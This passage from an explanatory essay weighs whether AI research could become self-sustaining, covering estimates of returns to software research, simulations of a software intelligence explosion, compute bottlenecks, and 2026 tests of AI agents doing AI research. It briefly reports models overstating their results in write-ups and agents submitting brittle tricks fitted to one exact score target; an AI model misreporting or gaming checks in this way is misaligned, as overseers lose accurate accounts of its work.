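|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Second | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Third | 5.4 | 1.9 |
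| Fourth | 7.3 | 1.5 |
| Fifth | 9.8 | 1.2 |
| Sixth | 13.2 | 0.9 |
| All six | 42.9 | 10.9 |

With *r* = 1.5, each doubling takes about a fifth less time than the one before. The times form a geometric series whose sum is 3/(1 − 0.794), or about 14.5 months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into that period. No real system can do this, so the formula must fail before then, but it can't be used to predict when.

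Progress can also be fast for a while when *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Software then improves about 30-fold in the first year. They think this is roughly how much AI now improves each year from software, hardware and spending combined.

This version of the loop puts a measurable quantity into Bostrom's equation. Recalcitrance becomes proportional to *A*^(1/*r* − 1), so it is constant when *r* = 1. In Benthall's case, where difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, *r* = 0.5. The falling recalcitrance that Bostrom assumes would need an infinite *r*, because a constant research effort would then keep doubling efficiency at regular intervals.

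### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate *r* from past human work. When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

The most careful estimates use an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Writing *R* for the research effort at a given moment, it is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, A^{-\beta} R^{\lambda}$$

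Here *θ* is a constant, *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *λ* measures how much faster research goes when more people do it at once. If researchers duplicate each other's work, *λ* is below 1. The returns to research are *r* = *λ*/*β*. Under full automation *R* is proportional to *A*, so the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). It rises over time only if *λ* is larger than *β*, which again means *r* is above 1.

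Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho applied this equation to five kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how much each update adds to its playing strength, and the researchers converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured research effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes.

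The researchers had much less data for the other four. According to *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI's summary of the work, the only output figure for each was an average growth rate over several years. The researchers started with a wide range of possible values for *r*, then narrowed it using that growth rate and a count of the people publishing on the subject.

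| Software | Central estimate of *r* | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Image recognition and other computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

If the assumptions hold, the ranges for the last four each have a 90 percent probability of containing the true value. Only the solvers' range is entirely above 1. For comparison, published estimates for the whole US economy are about 0.25 to 0.32, so returns to software research seem unusually high.

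The loop depends on how good AI researchers are and what it costs to run them, and none of these estimates measures quite that. The computer vision estimate is about the cost of training a model, and the reinforcement learning estimate is about how much experience a system needs. Even the chess estimate could be off, because fast progress may lead to more testing as well as result from it, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho could not separate the two effects.

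Eth and Davidson roughly estimated that *r* is about 4 for algorithms in general, because the typical algorithm became 28 percent more efficient each year while employment and degrees in computing grew by about 7 percent a year. They also argued that existing estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining and gains in what models can do. Their best guess for AI software was between 1 and 4. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world where hardware stops growing, because some past progress must have come from having more computers for experiments.

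This last correction could be larger. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, 2025) calculates from laboratory data that accounting for computers' contribution cuts the returns to about a third, which is below 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for computers, using data from four AI companies, but the results were inconclusive.

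The evidence therefore doesn't settle which side of the threshold *r* is on. If *r* is close to the threshold, it would also take a while to find out. Software would have to improve about a thousandfold before its doubling time roughly doubled, if *r* = 0.9, or roughly halved, if *r* = 1.1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which a system can start to amplify its own progress before anyone sees an acceleration.

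### Forethought's simulation

Knowing that *r* is above 1 isn't enough to predict how far or how fast progress would go. Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate both in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by simulating what happens after AI systems take over all AI research at one company. They assume that the company can replace each human researcher with 30 copies of an equally capable AI system, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They also assume that the company's computers stay the same and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or legal.

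The company then has 900 times as much research labor, but its progress speeds up by much less because the researchers still share the same computers for experiments and partly duplicate each other's work. In one of the simple formulas that Davidson and Houlden use, thinking 30 times as fast multiplies progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5, and having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by 30^0.3, or 2.8. Together, these multiply progress by about 15. Other methods, based mostly on surveys of a few AI researchers, gave between 5 and 28 for systems of about this ability. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements.

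The simulation draws four numbers at random from these ranges:

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from more researchers at once (similar to *λ*) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden reached their median for *r* by adjusting the 1.4 for computer vision. They doubled it to 2.8 because better training methods produce AI researchers that are more capable as well as cheaper, then raised it to 4 for improvements made after pretraining. They cut it to 3 because the supply of computers for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware. Finally, they subtracted 0.5 for progress made before full automation. Most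 of these adjustments are educated guesses, and the result depends on them. Without the initial doubling, it would be 0.6.

They also assume that software has recently doubled every three months, counting any improvement as a doubling if it is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. That definition makes their doubling time much shorter than the eight or nine months usually estimated for training efficiency. They think software has supplied about half of recent AI progress and more hardware the other half, so three years of overall progress equal six years of software progress, or 24 doublings.

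Davidson and Houlden's simulations gave a 57 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and an 18 percent chance that at least ten years would. For comparison, the field went from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 in the three years before ChatGPT, and from GPT-3.5 to o3, one of the early reasoning models, in the next three. The simulated progress would start from AI systems that already match human researchers.

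A short calculation shows how much of this result comes from the feedback loop. Suppose that *r* is exactly 1 in every run and there is no ceiling, so research gets its initial speed-up and then stays at that pace. Three years of progress in one year would need a speed-up of at least 6, and the range for the speed-up gives that a probability of about 60 percent. Here are all four results:

| Progress, and time it takes | Simulation | Speed-up alone |
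|---|---|---|
| 3 years in 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years in 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years in 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years in 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The simulation's one-year figures are almost the same with or without the loop, because progress accelerates further in some runs and slows down in others, and the two roughly cancel. The loop matters for the most extreme outcomes, where years of progress happen in a few months. So the simulation's best-known result depends mainly on how much 900 times the labor would initially speed up research, and the evidence for that is a few surveys and a simple formula.

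The median run also speeds up very little at first. With *r* at 1.2 and the fourth number at 0.3, each doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before. In the worked case with *r* = 1.5, setting the fourth number to 0.3 would lengthen the 14.5 months to about 45.

### What could stop the loop

The value of *r* already allows for ideas getting harder to find at a steady rate, but *r* itself could fall. Eth and Davidson accept that it must eventually reach zero, since research cannot improve software that is already as good as physics allows. However, they see no reason for this limit to be just above human level. Humans were only the first animals clever enough to do science, and the first AI researchers will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up.

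Davidson and Houlden quantify this argument. They assume that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ over 30 years of learning, and that training the first fully automated researchers will take about 10²⁸ operations. Training would then be 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. To allow for uncertainty, they use a range of 100 to a million times.

Davidson and Houlden also think that software could improve by another factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ beyond the brain's efficiency. The largest part of this estimate is based on the Chinchilla scaling law, under which a network should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A brain has around 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, counting one per second. By that standard it is far too big for its data, and a better-balanced network could learn as much with 10,000 to 100,000 times less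 computation. Nobody has shown that the scaling law applies to brains, though, and Davidson and Houlden call the distance to the ceiling a "massive remaining uncertainty". Their total estimate of 6 to 16 factors of ten is also much larger than any measured gain in training efficiency.

In their model, *r* falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress slows from then on. They admit the real decline could come much earlier or much later.

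Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI systems will probably be better at improving some parts of the software than others, so the software may also not have a single overall ceiling. Suppose two procedures each account for half the cost of training, and AI systems can improve only one. Even if they make that one free, the total cost falls only by half. Some parts, such as the code that keeps the chips busy, also have low ceilings. The result would be what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a time and then stalls on whatever AI systems can't improve.

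Fixed hardware causes a further difficulty if some algorithms pay off only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which ability equals

$$C = \min(A, T)\times T$$

where *T* is training compute. Better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*. After that they are useless until someone buys more computers, however many AI researchers there are. Davidson and Houlden's cut from 3 to 1.7 is meant to cover this problem, but they based it on image recognition, where two ways of measuring progress gave doubling times of 9 and 16 months. The right correction for language models might be much bigger. On the other hand, AI researchers might find designs that make better use of the large computers a company already has.

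New software also has to go into new models, and training a large one can take months. With *r* = 1.5, the sixth doubling in the table above takes less than a month, so the researchers would find improvements faster than they could train new models with them.

Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient training can also be shorter. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company can finish in a third of the time and use the remaining factor of 10 to make a better model. Some improvements, such as better tools and instructions for an existing model, need no long training run. They conclude that retraining would delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

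Davidson and Houlden tested this by requiring the length of training to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. They estimate that in an explosion the pace doubles after about five doublings of software. Under the new rule it takes six, because the company uses one of them to shorten the training run. The simulation then gave a 57 percent chance of three years of progress in one year and a 19 percent chance of ten, almost the same as before. This seems a good answer as long as companies can keep shortening their training runs. The simulation assumes they can and sets no minimum length.

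### Before full automation

Full automation is unlikely to arrive overnight. In another version of the simulation, AI systems at first add 10 percent to the pace of software progress, and their contribution grows over five years. The chance of ten years of progress in one year is 32 percent in this version, up from 18 percent, and the chance of three years of progress in one year is 59 percent. But this version also uses a higher median *r*, 1.7, and a more distant ceiling, because it starts earlier. Davidson and Houlden think these changes explain the more dramatic results.

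*AI 2027*, a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, describes faster progress. In it, AI goes from a superhuman programmer to a superintelligent AI researcher in about eight months, which Davidson and Houlden equate with roughly six years of progress at recent rates. They put the chance of even faster progress at about 20 percent.

The same group later built the AI Futures model, which starts from existing systems and also forecasts when automation will happen. It extends the trend in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete until it reaches an "Automated Coder", then models the effects on research. One of its developers estimated that task length was doubling every 5.5 months, and thought that AI was making software research only about 1.1 times as fast when the model came out.

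Thomas Kwa of METR reduced this model to eight parameters. His version, listed in METR's *Notes*, predicts that AI will do 99 percent of AI research and development in about 2032. If the last 1 percent still takes people as long as it does now, and nobody can skip it, research can't become more than 100 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden avoid this limit by starting their simulation once no human tasks remain, so it can't show when an explosion might begin.

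Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do much of the work. In their model, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computers if the product of three numbers is above 1:

1. the returns to research, *r*;
2. the proportional gain in research effort from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI);
3. the number of ECI points gained when software becomes about 2.7 times as efficient.

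If AI research is fully automated and hardware is fixed, doubling software doubles research effort. The second and third numbers then multiply to 1, so the condition reduces to the usual one, that *r* is above 1.

They put *r* at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third number is about 6.5. With these values, the loop would sustain itself if each ECI point raised research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. They had only a rough comparison for the second number, the productivity gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point.

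The product of the three numbers is then about 0.56, so the loop can't sustain itself, but it still amplifies progress from other sources. If these numbers stayed constant, software would eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as it would from growth in staff and computers alone, since 1/(1 − 0.56) is about 2.3.

The 9 percent could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, because it rests on staff self-reports. But 9 percent could also be too low now, because it is an average over more than a year and the gain per point has probably been rising. In a companion note with the same title, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) describe the calibration as very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure how much faster research goes when the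 models get better.

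## How much AI research AI systems can already do

The software loop works only if AI systems can do research, and most benchmarks measure that ability poorly. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that current benchmarks mainly test software engineering rather than coming up with ideas or deciding which to try first. In 2026 several groups ran tests that cover more of a researcher's work.

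### A contest to train a small model

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that began in May 2024. Contestants train a language model, starting from the smallest version of GPT-2, until its loss on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28. Everyone uses the same eight chips, and the shortest training time wins. Whoever sets a record publishes the new training program, so the next contestant can build on it.

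Over 82 records, up to April 2026, the time fell from about 45 minutes to under two, which METR counts as a 33-fold speed-up. Much of this came from catching up with existing work. METR analyzed the first 77 records and found that ideas taken directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing ideas made it another 3 times as fast, and new inventions another 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records, the Muon optimizer, was a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

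The official history credits four of the records to AI agents, which are models that write and run programs over many steps to complete a task. One agent found that the training program was ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, and none as an invention, but many recent records set by people were no deeper. Each of the four records also credits a person, and nobody has published how much that person helped or how many failed attempts came first.

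To get a cleaner comparison, METR ran agents on the speedrun itself and measured what it calls an expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. Let *g*(*x*) be the percentage by which an agent has cut the training time after spending *x* dollars, and let *h* be what it costs a person to cut it by 1 percent. The horizon *x*\* is the point where

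$$g(x^*) = \frac{x^*}{h}$$

With a smaller budget than this, the agent is the better buy. With a larger one, the human is.

METR estimated *h* partly by interviewing two leading contestants, who recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together gave a 9.8 percent improvement. METR also had a language model estimate the hours spent on every record, then raised those estimates because they were too low for the six. The result was about 16 hours for each 1 percent improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

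Six models then worked from record 78, each with up to $10,000 for computing and five days to spend it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement. Their apparent gains came from random variation in training times and disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final improvement of about 1.5 percent, roughly the gain from one or two human records.

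The agents made most of their gains early and then levelled off. If an agent's improvement stops at *G* percent, its horizon is *G* times *h*, however cheaply it got there. METR compares this to picking apples with an agent that can reach only the low branches. It picks those apples quickly, but sending it back to the same tree doesn't double the harvest. Other agents had already found some of the available improvements, since all four of the AI-credited records came before record 78.

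The dollar figures depend heavily on *h*, the cost for people to make a 1 percent improvement. If *h* is $10,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400, and if it is $1,000, the horizon falls to $120. METR thinks an *h* of $2,500 is probably too low, since it leaves out the research behind borrowed ideas and most of the time people spend thinking. One contestant put that background work at about 500 hours over a year. Even with the highest figure, the agents' contribution is small next to the roughly $250,000 of human labor that METR estimates went into the contest.

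The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the two best agents' work. He would have accepted about 70 percent of their ideas, and liked a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 had found. But he described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs", and thought they would be less useful for other models. He also rejected some as brittle tricks that worked only for this exact loss target.

### New ideas and open questions

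AI research includes inventing new methods as well as tuning existing programs. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether agents can invent a new training method. Epoch AI chose a recent method that the models had never seen, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI then asked agents to find a method that worked equally well, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments.

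The best attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully match the human method. Their training data included information about that method, so their results are weak evidence that they could have invented it.

This comparison is demanding because the human method is a success picked from the work of many research groups, and most researchers would probably not invent anything as good with the same budget. Without a group of people attempting the same task, we can't tell how far 15 percent is below a typical researcher's result. The result does suggest that these models could not yet replace the people who produce the best ideas.

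In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents still more freedom. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about describing and controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

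One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

Both agents had trouble deciding what the experiments meant and what to do next. They started with ambitious hypotheses similar to the researchers' first ideas, then dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the work. They finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

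Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. But the grades were far from the borderline, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same ways.

The AI reviewers did better than the agents they were reviewing. They pointed out many of the faults that the human experts found, and in fifteen rounds the agents' built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance. If models can recognize good research, developers could use their judgments as a reward in reinforcement learning. Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

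A much larger study from December 2026 also found that agents often lacked new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes 936 agents that worked for twelve weeks on topics such as the later stages of training language models, and published 936 studies. In a blind comparison, the agents' studies scored higher than recent human papers for rigor and clarity but lower for novelty and significance. Only 20 percent of them introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89 percent of the human papers. The agents' rigor scores may be too high, since reviewers who saw only the text missed errors in the code.

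### Where agents beat experienced researchers

The most impressive result is from a narrower kind of problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models. Existing benchmarks measure all ten, which include deception, made-up claims and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

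For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature and the other agents' results, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, and get a score. On each benchmark the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

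The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. The mean is zero if even one benchmark score fails to improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by raising only one score. A separate check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each researcher had published on the failure they worked on and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20 percent.

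The agents had an advantage over the researchers because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. But the winning methods worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large, so the improvements weren't just luck. Starting agents from the researchers' ideas gave no further benefit.

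In an experiment closer to self-improvement, Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours of attempts, that version scored 65 percent on a simulated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing for this audit, while Anthropic's own training has to cover many other problems.

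Opus 4.8 was therefore the model behind both the agents that beat 28 researchers and the ones whose papers got 1 and 2 out of 6. The main difference was that Chen and colleagues' agents could find out within an hour or so whether an idea worked. If only 2 percent of an agent's ideas are good, it has an 18 percent chance of finding at least one good idea in 10 attempts and a 95 percent chance in 150. Quick, automatic tests let an agent make up for poor judgment by trying many ideas. If a test takes weeks, or nobody can say in advance what would count as success, the agent has to be good at choosing which ideas to try.

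In 2026, Anthropic tested whether agents could train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and closed 97 percent of the performance gap to a model trained on correct answers.

Automatic scoring isn't enough by itself, though. Agents made little progress on the speedrun, which also has an exact score and quick experiments. People had already spent two years on it, so the remaining improvements probably required less obvious ideas. Chen and colleagues' agents, by contrast, mostly applied known methods to models that nobody had optimized for those benchmarks. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' proposals were variations on one published approach.

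Judgment may also improve. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. OpenAI has since released stronger models than any in these tests. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes how the company's researchers divided credit for those models between people and AI. The pretraining researchers attributed every key idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to a person. They said they had developed some of the ideas in GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training still attributed all the ideas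 they named to people.

### Whether developers work faster with AI

An AI system could speed up research by making people more productive, even without completing a project by itself. The natural way to measure this is a randomized trial. METR ran one in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they meant to do anyway, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

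METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It covered 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less, though the confidence intervals for both groups extended to a 9 percent slowdown. In February 2026, METR warned that these figures were unreliable and probably understated the speedup.

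The trial ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of those who did said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting anything that might take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore lost the tasks where AI would have helped most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Some developers also ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, which made it unclear how many hours a task had taken.

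This problem gets worse as the tools improve, because a trial needs people to work without AI, and fewer will agree to that as AI becomes more helpful. The first trial is still good evidence about experienced programmers in early 2025, but it is weak evidence about researchers using the models of late 2026. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or tasks that participants can't choose.

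### Research tasks inside the companies

For newer models, the best evidence comes from the AI companies' own records. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

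Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. So agents can't yet do all engineering work reliably either, at least in the large and complicated systems of an AI company.

At Anthropic, Claude led less than 1 percent of AI research and development in February and 26 percent in August, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. Infobae explains that "leading" means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and none of the measured work ran without supervision.

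The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a later essay, *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he uses company data to argue that forecasters have also overestimated what AI can do now. Many forecasters rely on METR's time horizon, and Naam uses a stricter version, the length of task at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time. After allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, he estimates this length on real work at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives a figure 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

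Part of this gap is expected, because METR's task lengths are based on generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who already knows the code might be up to ten times as fast. Naam accepts this but points out that the gap is bigger. Even the full factor of ten leaves a discrepancy of three or four times.

The choice of 80 percent also matters a great deal. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Assume that the log-odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), fall by a fixed amount whenever the length of a task doubles, and draw a line through the two success rates for each month:

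| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Length at 80% success (calculated) | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Length at 50% success (calculated) | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |

The 80 percent length hardly changes, as Naam says. But the 50 percent length more than doubles, at a rate of about one doubling every five months, close to the trend on METR's benchmark. Both trends rest on only two points, and most of the calculated lengths lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the same records can show near-stagnation or rapid progress, depending on the success rate chosen. This would happen if agents were getting better at long tasks but kept failing some short ones for reasons unrelated to length, such as a vague request.

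OpenAI warns that some of its improvement could also come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. But people who trust an agent more will give it harder problems, so its success rate could stay flat while its ability rises.

Agents with a low success rate can still be useful, since even one that fails half the time can save effort if its mistakes are easy to spot. In October, each OpenAI researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labor per calendar day. Naam himself mentions METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, though he cites economists who think increased spending explains much of it.

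His argument is stronger against forecasts of full automation that extend the benchmark trend, as the AI Futures model does. If a project has ten steps that all have to go right, and an agent succeeds at each one 80 percent of the time, the agent finishes the project only 11 percent of the time unless its errors are caught. At present, people usually catch them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work the agents present as finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

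## Does faster research need more computers?

The agents that beat 28 researchers could test each idea by training a small model for half an hour on one chip. Many ideas about large models need far more computing power to test. If a useful test occupied 1,000 chips for a day, a company with 100,000 research chips could run 100 tests a day. Shared among 1,000 researchers, that would give each a test every ten days, but shared among a million AI researchers, it would give each one every 27 years.

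The strongest objection to an explosion driven by software alone is that research needs chips to run experiments, and better software multiplies the researchers without adding chips. Tom Davidson sets out the skeptics' case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). AI researchers could speed up research at first by planning experiments better and wasting fewer of them. But ideas keep getting harder to find, so each discovery takes more experiments than the last. Once the experiments are as good as they can be, progress on a fixed number of chips gets slower and slower.

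### A formula for the bottleneck

Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function, a formula for how much two inputs produce together. Let *K* be the compute for experiments, *L* the research labor (human or AI) and *Y* the pace of research:

$$Y = \left(aK^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The constant *a* is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1, and *ρ* describes how well one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert *ρ* into the elasticity of substitution:

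$$\sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labor by about *σ* percent. The inputs are substitutes when *σ* is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. Trucks and drivers, for example, are complements, so a firm with ten trucks gains little from a hundredth driver.

To see what this means for AI research, measure both inputs so that they equal 1 today, set *a* to 0.5 and hold *K* fixed. If *ρ* = −0.5, the formula becomes

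$$Y = \left(0.5 + \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{L}}\right)^{-2}$$

Ten times the labor gives 2.3 times the research. As *L* grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and *Y* approaches a limit of 0.5^−2, or 4. If *ρ* = 0.5, ten times the labor gives 4.3 times the research and there is no limit. At *ρ* = 0 the formula becomes *K*^*a* *L*^(1−*a*), where extra labor always helps, but by less and less.

| *ρ* | *σ* | 10 times the labor | 900 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
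|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3× | 3.7× | 4× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.8× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2× | 30× | no limit |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3× | 240× | no limit |

The value of *ρ* makes less than a twofold difference with ten times the labor, but more than a sixtyfold difference with 900 times the labor, the amount in Davidson and Houlden's simulation.

One estimate of *σ* for labor and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7, which corresponds to *ρ* of about −0.4. Analysts at Epoch AI argued that a bottleneck this strong would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. The table supports their pessimism. Making three years of overall AI progress in one year would require software to improve six times as fast as it does now, but at *ρ* = −0.4 an unlimited number of AI researchers could make it improve only 5.7 times as fast.

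Davidson and Houlden avoid this ceiling by setting *σ* to exactly 1. Their formula gave an initial speed-up of 15. With the same labor, it would give about 7.5 at *ρ* = −0.2 and 4.3 at *ρ* = −0.4.

Whitfill and Wu work out what substitution means for the feedback loop. Let *r* be the returns to research when labor and compute grow together. On fixed hardware, with AI doing all the research, the condition for an explosion depends on *σ*:

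- If *σ* is above 1, *r* has to be above 1, as in the simple loop.
- If *σ* is exactly 1, (1 − *a*)*r* has to be above 1, because only the labor is growing. With *a* at 0.5, *r* has to be above 2.
- If *σ* is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu consider that last possibility fairly implausible, because it would let human researchers cause an explosion without any AI. The middle case explains the correction in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which gives compute a weight of about two-thirds and so reduces *r* to about a third of its original value. Tadepalli's 2026 model leaves out experiment compute, so his conditions for an explosion hold only if experiment compute isn't a bottleneck.

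A ceiling still leaves room for a growth spurt. At *ρ* = −0.2, research could become many times faster before it levelled off.

### What four companies' budgets suggest

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure *σ* for AI research itself. If *w* is the wage and *p* the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will choose *K* and *L* so that

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

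*σ* is the slope of a line through the data, which consist of 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Headcounts came from a commercial database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and compute prices from chip rental prices.

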